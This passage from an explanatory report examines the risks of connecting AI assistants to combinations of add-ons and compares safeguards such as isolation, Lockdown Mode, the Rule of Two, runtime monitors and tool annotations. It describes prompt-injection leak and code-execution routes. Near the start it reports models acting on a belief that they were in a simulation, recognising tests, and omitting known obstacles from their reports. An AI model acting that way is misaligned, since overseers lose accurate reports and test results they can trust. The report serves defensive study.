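The internet connection was effectively an add-on that nobody had listed. It gave the models access to real systems, which made the configuration much more dangerous than the one the testers had planned. No covering array would have included it, and a static check of the planned configuration would have found nothing wrong. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to its products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

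Mythos 5's reasoning shows why simulated tests can be hard to interpret. The model noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A test with simulated tools may therefore measure what a model does when it thinks nothing is at stake, which could make the model look more dangerous than it would be in an office. A model could also look safer than it would be there, if it behaves better because it suspects a test.

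The incidents were also rare, occurring in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. This isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, but a test of 300 runs would almost certainly miss events this rare.

While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch that its first review had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, the fourth incident involved the same partner and another misconfigured environment, and the wider search found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic's later assessment contradicts this explanation, so the original account of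 the models' reasons needs some caution.

Anthropic now requires cybersecurity tests to run, by default, in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Someone must verify this before every evaluation. The same precaution makes sense for testing add-ons, even when the task has nothing to do with hacking. Before the first run, the tester should try to reach the internet from inside the environment through every tool and confirm that each attempt fails.

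### Add-ons that nobody has written yet

A developer can draw conclusions about future add-ons from their capabilities. Suppose the developer runs the static check with an imaginary add-on that can read private documents and change files, and the check finds nothing forbidden. The result then holds for any future add-on that can do only those two things, whoever writes it. Before connecting a new add-on, an integrator can check whether it meets that condition. The result doesn't cover an add-on that can do something the developer didn't include, such as operate laboratory equipment, or one whose author later gives it new powers.

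Test runs are harder to extend in this way. The 57,000 clean runs put upper bounds on the failure rates of the 190 pairs tested, but not on the failure rate of any pair that includes a 21st add-on. Random sampling would support a broader claim. If a tester drew 300 add-ons at random from a registry, tested each thoroughly and found no failures, then probably fewer than about 1% of the add-ons in that registry would fail the same test. But that estimate applies only to the registry on the day of the draw. Next year's add-ons may come from different authors and do different things, and an attacker who has read the test results can design one to do something the tester never tried.

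## Which technical limits reduce the risk of untested combinations?

In January 2026 the security company Cyata published three flaws in Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, the program most software developers use to track changes to their code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* reports that, in the most serious case, an attacker could run code on a user's computer by using the Git server together with a component that could write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server. Neither server was meant to run programs. The attacker only had to get a prompt injection into something the assistant would read, such as a project's description.

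The Git server could create a repository (a folder whose history Git tracks) anywhere on the computer, and the filesystem server could then write files into it. Some Git features run commands, and control over both the repository and its contents was enough to trigger one of those features.

The Git server also had faults of its own, so this is not a clean example of two safe parts becoming dangerous together. The server ignored the setting that was supposed to confine it to one repository, and an attacker could use it to delete files. To run code, however, an attacker needed both the Git server and a way to write files. Many code editors can write files themselves, so the harness sometimes provided that ability.

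Anthropic did not accept Cyata's first report, from June 2025, which covered only the Git server's access to other folders. In July Cyata sent a second report, which demonstrated code execution and described another flaw. Anthropic reopened the case that month and accepted it in September. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Patches Git MCP Server Flaws Enabling Prompt-Injection RCE*, Anthropic removed the tool for creating repositories and added stricter checks to other tools. GitLab lists the repository flaw as fixed in version 2025.9.25, but Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18 or later, which fixes all three flaws. Cyata also advises users to check which servers they run together.

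That fix closed one known route. Other limits can block combinations that nobody has tested, though some do so much more reliably than others.

### Software limits and model compliance

An integrator could tell the office assistant in its prompt never to send private documents to strangers. This relies on the model complying, which a prompt injection tries to prevent. If the harness instead blocks every call to the mail sender, no email goes out, whatever the model writes.

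Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes a program called nono that has the operating system enforce a list of what an agent may access. The model cannot override this list. OpenClaw can run tool calls in a container, a closed-off environment on the same computer, if the user turns this on, but its documentation says the container is "not a perfect security boundary". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

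Some limits combine the two approaches. A model decides which actions to block, and software blocks them. These limits can make failures rarer, but they still fail when that model makes a mistake.

### Removing a capability

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT closes many of the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, along with warning labels for some riskier features, and personal accounts started to get it on 4 June. It is optional. Once it is on, users lose several functions:

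- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date.
- ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web and may not show images in ordinary answers.
- Deep research and agent mode are unavailable.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor cannot use the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, although users can still upload them.

Lockdown Mode uses only stored pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. This prevents the kind of leak that was possible with the office assistant, whose web reader could send out private text by putting it in the address of a page it requested. Fetching an image from the web would also send a request to the image's host.

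OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* warns that a prompt injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Neither OpenAI document gives a measured reduction in successful attacks.

Connected apps are the main gap in Lockdown Mode. On personal accounts, it blocks live connections and actions that change data. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that apps could still use data they had already copied to OpenAI. In organisation workspaces, administrators choose the apps, and Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn them all off. An administrator who allows an app that sends email may therefore make it possible for data to leak again.

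OpenAI advises administrators against even read-only use of apps they don't trust. A query sends its text to whoever runs the app, so if the office assistant searches a stranger's database, the search terms could contain part of a contract. A tester looking for ways data can leave should therefore count every add-on that runs on someone else's machine.

OpenAI also says that risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

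### Forbidding a combination

An integrator can also keep each capability available but forbid a dangerous combination of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

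The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more. It applies to an injected instruction to delete the worker's files because deleting files changes something, even though it leaks nothing. It would also have covered a coding assistant with the Git and filesystem servers without anyone knowing about the flaw, provided the assistant read outside text and could open and change private files. Spera's closure, by contrast, would have flagged the pair only if someone had written a rule for that route to running code.

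With all three add-ons, the office assistant has all three properties. The integrator can restrict any one of them:

| Property to restrict | What the assistant could still do |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read private documents and send email, but open only pages from trusted authors |
| Private data | Read any page and send email, but open no private documents |
| Changes and outside communication | Read private documents and stored web pages, but email only trusted recipients or send only drafts the worker has approved |

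With the live web reader, the third row needs another control, because requesting a page is also outside communication. In Meta's example, a travel assistant visits only addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it has built itself.

An agent can sometimes change, partway through a session, which two properties it has. Meta describes an agent that first uses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text from the web is still in the context. Starting a new session clears the context, but a harness that saves memories between sessions could bring the text back, so a tester should check what carries over.

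Meta notes that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. It also would not prevent the failure in Zhang and colleagues' example of Bob and the bank accounts, which involves no hostile text.

### Admission rules for add-ons

An operating system or a registry can also refuse add-ons that don't meet certain conditions. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set out five requirements for servers that want a place in the Windows registry of MCP servers:

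1. The publisher signs the code, so Windows can verify where it came from and revoke it later.
2. The server cannot change its tool definitions while it is running.
3. The server's interfaces go through security testing.
4. The server has a package identity, a fixed name that Windows can recognise.
5. The server declares the privileges it needs.

The second requirement addresses attacks like the one on WhatsApp users that the NSA described, in which a server replaced a harmless tool description after installation. Some researchers call this a "rug pull" (Microsoft, 2025). However, if the office assistant's web reader runs on its developer's machine, a fixed definition would not stop the developer from switching it to live requests.

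The plan also included a Windows proxy, a program that would sit between AI applications and servers to enforce permissions and keep records. Users would have to approve each application's access to each tool.

Microsoft said the requirements might change, and announced a public preview in *Furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers governed by security* (November 2025). Origin's technical analysis *ODR* (March 2026) found the feature only in test versions of Windows, behind a setting for experimental features. Registered servers ran under a separate user account and needed explicit permission to reach the user's own files, but developers did not have to register their servers.

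Microsoft's *MCP server overview* says that Windows keeps servers without a package identity out of the registry and the contained environment, unless the user turns on "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Microsoft had therefore implemented package identity and isolation, but they covered only servers that used the system and users who left its protections on.

Most of these requirements would have done little to prevent the problem with the Git and filesystem servers. Both servers came from a known publisher, and neither had to change its tools for the problem to occur. Security testing might have found the Git server's faults. Enforced privilege limits would probably have helped most, because a Git server confined to one project folder could not have created a repository elsewhere.

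### Checking the whole installed set

Admission rules examine each add-on separately, so they can let in two add-ons that are dangerous together. Wang and colleagues propose a checker for skills that examines the whole set. When a user installs a skill, the checker combines the new skill's capabilities with those of the skills already installed and looks for forbidden patterns that the old set did not match. It blocks the installation if a new pattern is critical, gives a warning if the pattern is less serious, and otherwise allows the installation. A second mode lists the pairs of skills responsible, with the evidence for each.

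If the capability labels are correct, the checker catches every match with its ten patterns, but the labels are often wrong. On a sample of 50 skills, the scanner's labels for reading files agreed with a language model's labels barely more often than chance would predict. Privileges that authors declare and the operating system enforces would be a much better basis for the check.

False alarms would be a serious problem. The audit of SkillReact covered 100 hits for the five patterns rated critical, and the auditor accepted only 15 as real risks. If installations produced hits of similar quality, most blocks would be mistakes. More than half of the skills in the study also matched a pattern on their own, so the checker would warn about or block them even if the user had nothing else installed.

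The first mode also reports only new patterns. Suppose a user accepts a warning about combining a skill that reads files with one that sends data. Adding a third skill that sends data to a less trustworthy place would not trigger another warning, because the installed set already matches the pattern. The second mode would list the new pair, but the user would have to read the list to notice it.

### Checking actions before they happen

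A runtime monitor waits until the agent is about to act. Zhang and colleagues built one for their self-updating harness. It works in four steps:

1. The monitor keeps a map of component versions and the groups of them that might interact.
2. When a component changes, the monitor looks at the nearby part of the map and proposes new groups. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, discards the implausible ones.
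3. During a task, the monitor tracks which components have played a part in the current action.
4. When every member of a group has played a part, the monitor checks the combination before the action takes effect.

This avoids checking every action. The team compared it with a version that did check every action, using the 43 failures they had already found between pairs of updates:

| Test set | Known failures | Left after checking every action | Left with the monitor | Actions the monitor checked | Added time per task, every action | Added time per task, monitor |
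|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 | 1 | 2 | 33.6% | 103.9 s | 32.5 s |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20.1% | 139.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 | 0 | 1 | 24.6% | 80.5 s | 19.8 s |

The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures. Zhang and colleagues report a residual failure rate of at most 1.27%, which is 2 of the 157 eligible AgentDojo combinations. Most of those combinations were safe even without the monitor, so this rate is a poor measure of how often the monitor misses a real problem. It missed two of the 22 combinations that failed, or about 9%.

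The monitor can check only the groups on its map, so it never checks a group that Qwen3-8B has wrongly discarded. The limit therefore relies partly on a model's judgment, even though software stops the action. The experiments also did not include attackers, who might write an add-on's description to make a dangerous group look implausible.

It is also unclear how many tasks the monitor prevented agents from completing. With the monitor, they completed their tasks in 59.2% of the AgentDojo combinations, about the same as when the checker examined every action. But the comparison includes no completion rate for agents without any safety mechanism.

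### Asking the user

Approval prompts are easy to add, but people often stop reading them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's early finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Missing known dangerous commands in a test is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most requests are probably safe. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

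Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer automation. The company says that teams using its auto mode, in which a model makes the permission decisions, submit about 25% more code changes. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and it weakens the Rule of Two wherever an agent has all three properties and relies on a person to approve every action.

An 11% miss rate for dangerous commands is also high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 69% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifier might catch every version of one attack and miss every version of another.

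Combinations make it harder for users to judge what to approve. An approval prompt usually shows one action, such as opening a contract or requesting a web page, and either may look reasonable by itself. The user would have to remember what the assistant had read earlier to see that the two together could leak the contract.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, although some of those rejections were probably about quality, not safety. Asking for approval only at important moments, such as before the first email to a new recipient, might therefore work better than asking about every file. But approving a plan doesn't protect against an injection that arrives later, unless the software also stops the agent from departing from the plan.

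### Do strict limits make add-ons pointless?

People connect tools so that an assistant can find information and act on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* argues that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Strict limits can also backfire if people switch them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that frequent approval requests prevent users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers bypass the permission checks altogether. A moderate limit may protect people better than a strict one if they are less likely to switch it off.

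Few people may need the strictest settings. OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for people who handle sensitive data, and says most users don't need it. A company could require it for its lawyers and leave it off for staff who work only with public information.

Many jobs also don't need every capability at once. The office worker could use one session to research a supplier on the web and another, without web access, to summarise the contract and email it to a colleague, though this is less convenient. The separation fails if the worker copies text from a hostile page into the second session, so it works best when the harness controls what moves between the sessions.

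An integrator can also restrict a tool without removing it. A mail tool that delivers only to colleagues is still useful for most internal work. Its safety then depends on the recipient list being correct rather than on how well the model resists prompt injection.

These replies are convincing for work that people can divide or narrow. They are much weaker for an assistant that manages an inbox, which has to read messages from strangers, consult private correspondence and reply to people outside the company. Meta admits that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit into its rule, especially background work where nobody is available to approve actions. An inbox assistant that works unattended has to rely on a model to resist injections or spot dangerous actions, and either defense can fail. A developer with limited test runs should use many of them on configurations like this.

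## What do developers disclose about combinations now?

A company that wants an assistant to manage an inbox unattended needs to know which add-ons the developer tested it with and how often it failed. The AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, provides the broadest evidence on what developers publish.

### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked up the same 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, for a total of 1,350 entries. Seven of them divided the work by question instead of by product to keep the answers consistent, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. The team used public documents, websites, demonstrations and papers, and ran no tests of its own. Each developer had four weeks to correct its entries. About 23% replied, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

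Most developers had published very little about the safety of the finished agent:

- Only four agents had a system card of their own, as opposed to one for the model inside: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests.
- For 23 agents, the researchers found no information about testing by third parties.

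These counts are a little rough. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use does not appear under that name among the 30 products on the AI Agent Index website, and a case study in the paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a card of this kind. The paper also reports documented third-party testing for only three agents, although seven of the 30 should remain after excluding the 23 without information. The difference may be due to developers who mention outside testing without documenting it. An error of two or three agents would not change the general picture.

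The number of empty entries also differs between versions. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from 20 February 2026, gives 198. The later conference version of the paper and the current website both give 227, or about 17% of the total, so that is the figure to use. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety topics such as guardrails, risk evaluations and known incidents (about 56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%).

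An entry of "None found" means that the researchers found nothing public, so the developer may still have run tests. They used "None" only for a confirmed absence. They acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations and documents in languages other than English and Mandarin.

Some developers disclose that a test took place but not what it found. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reports that the security firm PacketLabs tried to break into its Breeze agents. Staufer and colleagues found no methodology or results, so a customer can't tell which tools were connected during the test.

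### What "ecosystem interaction" means in the Index

The Index has a category called "ecosystem interaction", which might seem to cover combinations. Its four fields are mostly about how an agent behaves towards people and websites:

| Field | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Does the agent tell people it is an AI? | 21 of 30 have no documented default |
| Can websites recognise it technically? | 7 publish stable identifying details; 6 imitate an ordinary Chrome browser |
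| Which connection standards does it support? | 20 support MCP; 6 support Agent-to-Agent, a protocol for communication between agents |
| How does it treat websites' rules for automated visitors? | 16 have no clear statement |

Only the field on connection standards concerns add-ons. It records whether an agent can connect to them, but not whether anyone has tested the agent with a particular MCP server.

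Platforms on which businesses build their own agents are the most likely to support MCP (12 of 13 do), but their developers tend to disclose the least about risks. These platforms have the largest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Staufer and colleagues explain that these developers define safety mainly as legal compliance and data security, and often leave the guardrails to the customer.

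In 2025, security researchers found that an attacker could use a web address to make Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, extract data from services the user had connected to it. The attack needed both the browser and a connected service. Perplexity has published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

### System cards

The four agent-specific system cards are more useful than a card for a model alone, because they cover a model working with tools. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI tested for jailbreaks, false statements, help with weapons and hacking, and other risks. The agent works in a virtual browser and a command line with limited network access. OpenAI supplied all the main parts of this combination, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would behave with a customer's add-ons.

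OpenAI organises its main system cards around models. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, AI self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. OpenAI's formal conclusions, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, while only Astra meets the "High" threshold for self-improvement.

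Such a threshold shows how cautious OpenAI thinks it should be with a model. An integrator can't use it to predict how the model will behave with a particular file reader and mail sender. The harness alone can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzles showed.

According to other findings that thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on a task. If an add-on fails and the model doesn't mention it, the user may trust an incomplete result. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was in a test, which makes it harder to predict its behaviour with real tools from tests with simulated ones.

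OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a smaller card from October, has one section on prompt injection and another called "Broken Search Tool". Both are relevant to add-ons, since an outside server can deliver hostile text or stop working. But a broken search tool is a fault in one part, and a model that handles it well may still be unsafe when a working search tool is connected to a working mail sender.

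Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports some scores with and without named tools, as in the chart-reading test. An integrator could use this kind of comparison for safety, but the chart test measures ability, and Anthropic chose the tools. Google's card among the four agent-specific ones is for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a 2025 release, so the Index doesn't show what Google discloses about its 2026 models.

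The developer makes the claims in a system card and decides which tests to include. Outside testers sometimes check part of the work. Claude, ChatGPT and Codex were the only agents in the Index with documented third-party testing. But a check on a model's test results does not cover add-ons that were not part of the test.

Some of the protections described in a system card also depend on the user's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, distinguishes protections in the model, such as training against prompt injection, from protections in the product, such as isolation and configurable network access. A developer who gives Codex wider network access weakens the product protections but keeps those in the model. OpenAI puts a warning on that setting.

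### OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels

The warning is one of the "Elevated Risk" labels that OpenAI announced in February 2026, together with Lockdown Mode. The labels apply to what OpenAI calls a short list of existing capabilities in ChatGPT, its browser ChatGPT Atlas, and Codex. OpenAI says the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks of some network-related features.

OpenAI's example is network access in Codex, which lets the assistant look up documentation, for example. On the settings screen, a developer can turn access on, limit it to a list of websites and choose which types of request to allow. The label appears there with an explanation of what the setting changes, what risks it may introduce and when it is appropriate.

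According to OpenAI's help article *Elevated Risk labels*, prompt injection is the most common risk among the labelled features. OpenAI offers these features as optional early access, outside its standard warranties, and advises people to turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risks. The label therefore marks both a technical danger and a difference in what OpenAI promises.

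OpenAI decides both when to apply a label and when to remove it. In February it said it would remove a label once security advances had sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. The help article says only that OpenAI "may" remove a label once it determines that the risks are reasonably mitigated. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate or requires an outside check. If a label disappears, users will know that OpenAI changed its judgment but not which test result led to the change.

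Each label describes one feature. If a developer uses Codex on a public project with no secrets, a prompt injection could still do damage, but there would be little private data to steal. If the folder also held confidential contracts, the same setting could let those contracts leak. OpenAI mentions private data as a reason for users to think carefully, but users have to work out for themselves what else the assistant can reach.

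A warning label on one feature can still help prevent a dangerous combination. Data can leak only if it has a way out, so a user who sees the warning and leaves network access off has closed one route, whatever else is connected. The label helps less when the user needs the feature, because a general warning about prompt injection doesn't identify which other add-on to disconnect.

### MCP tool annotations

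System cards and Elevated Risk labels come from the model's developer. Tool annotations come from the author of the add-on. They have been part of MCP since March 2025, and consist of a display title and four yes-or-no hints about a tool:

| Hint | What the author declares | Assumed if the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite something, not just add to it | Yes |
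| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a tool's author declares nothing, the harness should assume that the tool can change or destroy things and reach the outside world. But Model Context Protocol maintainers reported in March 2026 that many servers had no annotations and that harnesses differed in how strictly they applied the defaults.

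The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest author can label a tool read-only and still have it delete files. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a harness could use information that couldn't be trusted. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that harnesses should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers settled on calling annotations hints and letting each harness's developers decide how much weight to give them.

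The rule therefore depends on what counts as a trusted server. An organisation that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their annotations. Elsewhere, according to the March post, most harnesses treat a server as trusted once it is installed. A user who installs a server is in effect vouching for its author's claims, usually with no way to check them. As of March, no harness showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent was a read-only mode from GitHub, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

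### How accurate annotations can still allow a leak

Suppose every author of the office assistant's tools is honest and careful. The annotations would look roughly like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| Web reader with stored pages | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
| Web reader with live requests | Yes | Does not apply | Yes |
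| Mail sender | No | No | Yes |

The web reader that makes live requests has the same annotations as the one that reads stored pages, although only the live one can send private text out in a web address. Both are marked read-only because fetching a page changes nothing, and open-world because strangers wrote the pages. If the author switches the tool from stored pages to live requests, its annotations can stay the same and still be accurate.

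Harnesses most commonly use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation. A harness might reasonably let read-only tools from trusted servers run without asking. With the file reader and the live web reader, a prompt injection could then make the assistant open a contract and request a web address containing the contract's text, all without a confirmation prompt. This could happen even though every annotation was true and the harness followed its rule.

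A better rule could use the same hints to stop the leak. The maintainers suggest blocking open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. Once the file reader had opened the contract, the harness would refuse to run the web reader or the mail sender. However, none of the four hints identifies private data. The harness could guess that a tool with no outside contact reads private files, but a calculator would carry the same hint. That guess could also miss an email reader, which handles private messages but is open-world because strangers write to the inbox.

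The maintainers recognise this limitation, pointing out that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on the other tools in the session. One of the proposals for new annotations covers trust and sensitivity. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after they ran into gaps when using MCP in their own products. A reader of Willison's newsletter had suggested a similar scheme, with separate labels for tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out, and software that prevents all three from being combined.

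Such marks would still describe one tool at a time, but a harness could combine them to assess a whole session. That would be a large improvement for tools with honest authors. Isolation and network controls would still be necessary, because a dishonest author could answer the new questions falsely too.

These proposals have progressed slowly. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the main changes in the July 2026 version of the protocol, includes none to the four hints. A group formed to study annotations counts six separate proposals in its charter, but the group can only make recommendations.

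The group is considering whether to annotate the results that tools return as well as the tools themselves. The office assistant's file reader opens both confidential contracts and the canteen menu, so any single label for the tool will be wrong for one of them. If the file reader labelled each document it opened, the harness could block the web reader after a contract but not after the menu.

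## What should a statement of operating limits say?

A system card describes a model and a tool annotation describes one tool, so a company that wants an inbox assistant can't learn from either which combinations are safe. A statement of operating limits could fill this gap by listing the conditions under which the developer has tested a model. The developer would make no claim about the model outside those conditions. Makers of medicines, medical devices, aircraft and self-driving vehicles already state limits on how people may combine or use their products.

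### Medicines

Doctors often prescribe several drugs at once, and one drug can change the effect of another. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024) states that testing every combination in patients is not feasible. (ICH is a body through which regulators from different regions agree on common guidelines.) Companies instead test a new drug with a few representative drugs.

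This works because many interactions involve a shared enzyme. Enzymes, mostly in the liver, break down many drugs. If one drug blocks an enzyme, other drugs that depend on that enzyme can build up in the blood. The testing has three main steps:

1. In the laboratory, the company identifies the enzymes that break down the new drug.
2. In a clinical study, people take the new drug with and without an index drug, one that has a strong and well-established effect on one of those enzymes.
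3. The company compares people's total exposure to the new drug in the two cases. If a strong blocker makes no difference, the company can generally assume that other blockers of the same enzyme won't either.

The company also checks whether the new drug is itself a blocker. It counts as a strong blocker if it raises exposure to a sensitive index drug at least fivefold, a moderate one if at least twofold, and a weak one if at least 1.25-fold. These classes help people predict interactions between drugs that nobody has tested together.

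The results of drug interaction studies reach patients through the label. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020) lists finding the essential information for the label as one purpose of these studies. Depending on the risk, the advice may be to avoid a combination, change a dose, take the drugs at different times, monitor the patient or switch to another drug. The company has to do the testing, and doctors, pharmacists and patients have to act on the results.

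AI has no known equivalent of the shared enzyme. Access comes closest, since any add-on that can send data out can complete a leak, whoever wrote it. But access doesn't predict how often a model will misuse that access. Nobody has identified an "index add-on", meaning one where any model that behaves well with it will also behave well with every less powerful add-on.

Drug testing sometimes has the same difficulty. There are no established index drugs for transporters, the proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells, so companies often test the drugs that patients are most likely to take together. According to the EMA guideline, those results may be difficult to extrapolate to other drugs. Similarly, AI developers can test the most popular add-ons, but should claim little about the rest. They also have the problem that an add-on, unlike a drug's molecule, can change every week.

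### Medical devices

The FDA's *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) covers devices that exchange information with other products and use the information they receive. In one of its examples, a device sends a patient's weight in kilograms to another that expects pounds, and the patient could die even though each device works correctly.

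The amount of testing depends on what the manufacturer claims. If a device is meant to work with a few specific products, the manufacturer can test it with those and name them. If it is meant to work with a class of products, the manufacturer can test it against its interface specification and with representative products from that class. The label should then state the interface's requirements and limits, including anything users should not do with it.

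The FDA also asks manufacturers to separate the precautions they have taken from those that others, such as the installer, must take. It suggests supplying test scenarios so users can check that the device is still safe and effective as part of a larger system. An AI developer could likewise publish a few test tasks, including one with a hostile web page, for integrators to run on the finished assistant.

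In non-binding guidance, the FDA describes interoperability as a risk that manufacturers share with hospitals, care providers and patients. Manufacturers should plan for foreseeable misuse, but the FDA accepts that they can't be responsible for every use outside the interface's purpose.

Medical devices are an imperfect comparison for AI tools because the two exchange different kinds of data. A medical device exchanges a limited range of data, such as a weight in a stated unit, so the manufacturer can define acceptable values and test what happens outside them. Many AI tools return free text, and a web page containing a hostile instruction is valid output for a web reader, so a tool can meet its specification and still cause a leak.

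### Aircraft

An aircraft can collect many modifications over its life. In the United States, a company that sells a modification, such as floats for landing on water, can get a supplemental type certificate for it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *How Do I Determine Supplemental Type Certificate (STC) Compatibility?*, a pamphlet from the FAA's Anchorage office, explains that the agency evaluates only the modification on the certificate. Floats and a more powerful engine might each be acceptable alone but make the aircraft unstable together. Skis and a larger propeller can leave the propeller too little clearance.

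These are compositional failures, and the FAA has long known about them. In *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issues* (2001), the FAA asked a committee to study the effects of several complex structural modifications on one airliner.

Certificates for use on more than one aircraft must include the sentence "The installer must determine whether this design change is compatible with previously approved modifications." According to the FAA's *Compatibility of Changes to Type Design Installed on Aircraft* (2016), the owner gives the installer the aircraft's records. The installer looks for conflicts with earlier modifications, gets engineering help if the question is too difficult, and tells the owner about any problem, but doesn't have to design a solution. The assessment should be repeated when the aircraft changes role, for instance from carrying cargo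 to carrying passengers. If two modifications have conflicting operating limits, the FAA must approve any new limits.

Sometimes a certificate covers a combination of changes. One described in the FAA pamphlet lets a de Havilland DHC-2 fly at 5,500 pounds with a particular model of floats and also provides for enlarged rear windows. Installers can rely on that combination because somebody checked it before the FAA issued the certificate. Adding a larger baggage area would require a new check. An AI developer's list of tested configurations could work the same way.

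However, an aircraft installer who fits floats works from maintenance records and signs for the result, and the floats stay as they were when checked. The person connecting a remote add-on to an AI office assistant may be an office worker with no records and no engineer to call, and whoever wrote the add-on can change it overnight.

### Automated driving

Makers of self-driving vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) includes limits on the environment, the area and the time of day in its definition. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

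iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* summarises an international standard that sets out a common way to describe these conditions. Only a vehicle at the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain. An AI developer that invites customers to connect its model to anything comes close to claiming an unlimited domain without the tests to support it.

Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must also detect when the conditions no longer hold, then hand control to a human driver or reach a safe state by itself. If the vehicle cannot be shown to be safe enough within the stated conditions, the developer may have to narrow them. Most of the duty is therefore on the developer, and safety doesn't depend on passengers knowing the limits.

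A harness could follow this example. If a tool's description changed or somebody connected a fourth add-on, it could switch off the mail sender until a person had checked the new configuration. But some changes are harder for a harness to detect than darkness or bad weather is for a car. A harness usually can't tell that a remote web reader has switched from stored pages to live requests, and an attacker can write an add-on that appears to meet every stated condition.

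### Agent cards and bills of materials

People have proposed several kinds of document for AI agents, most of which describe what an agent contains or can do. Two of them are called "agent cards."

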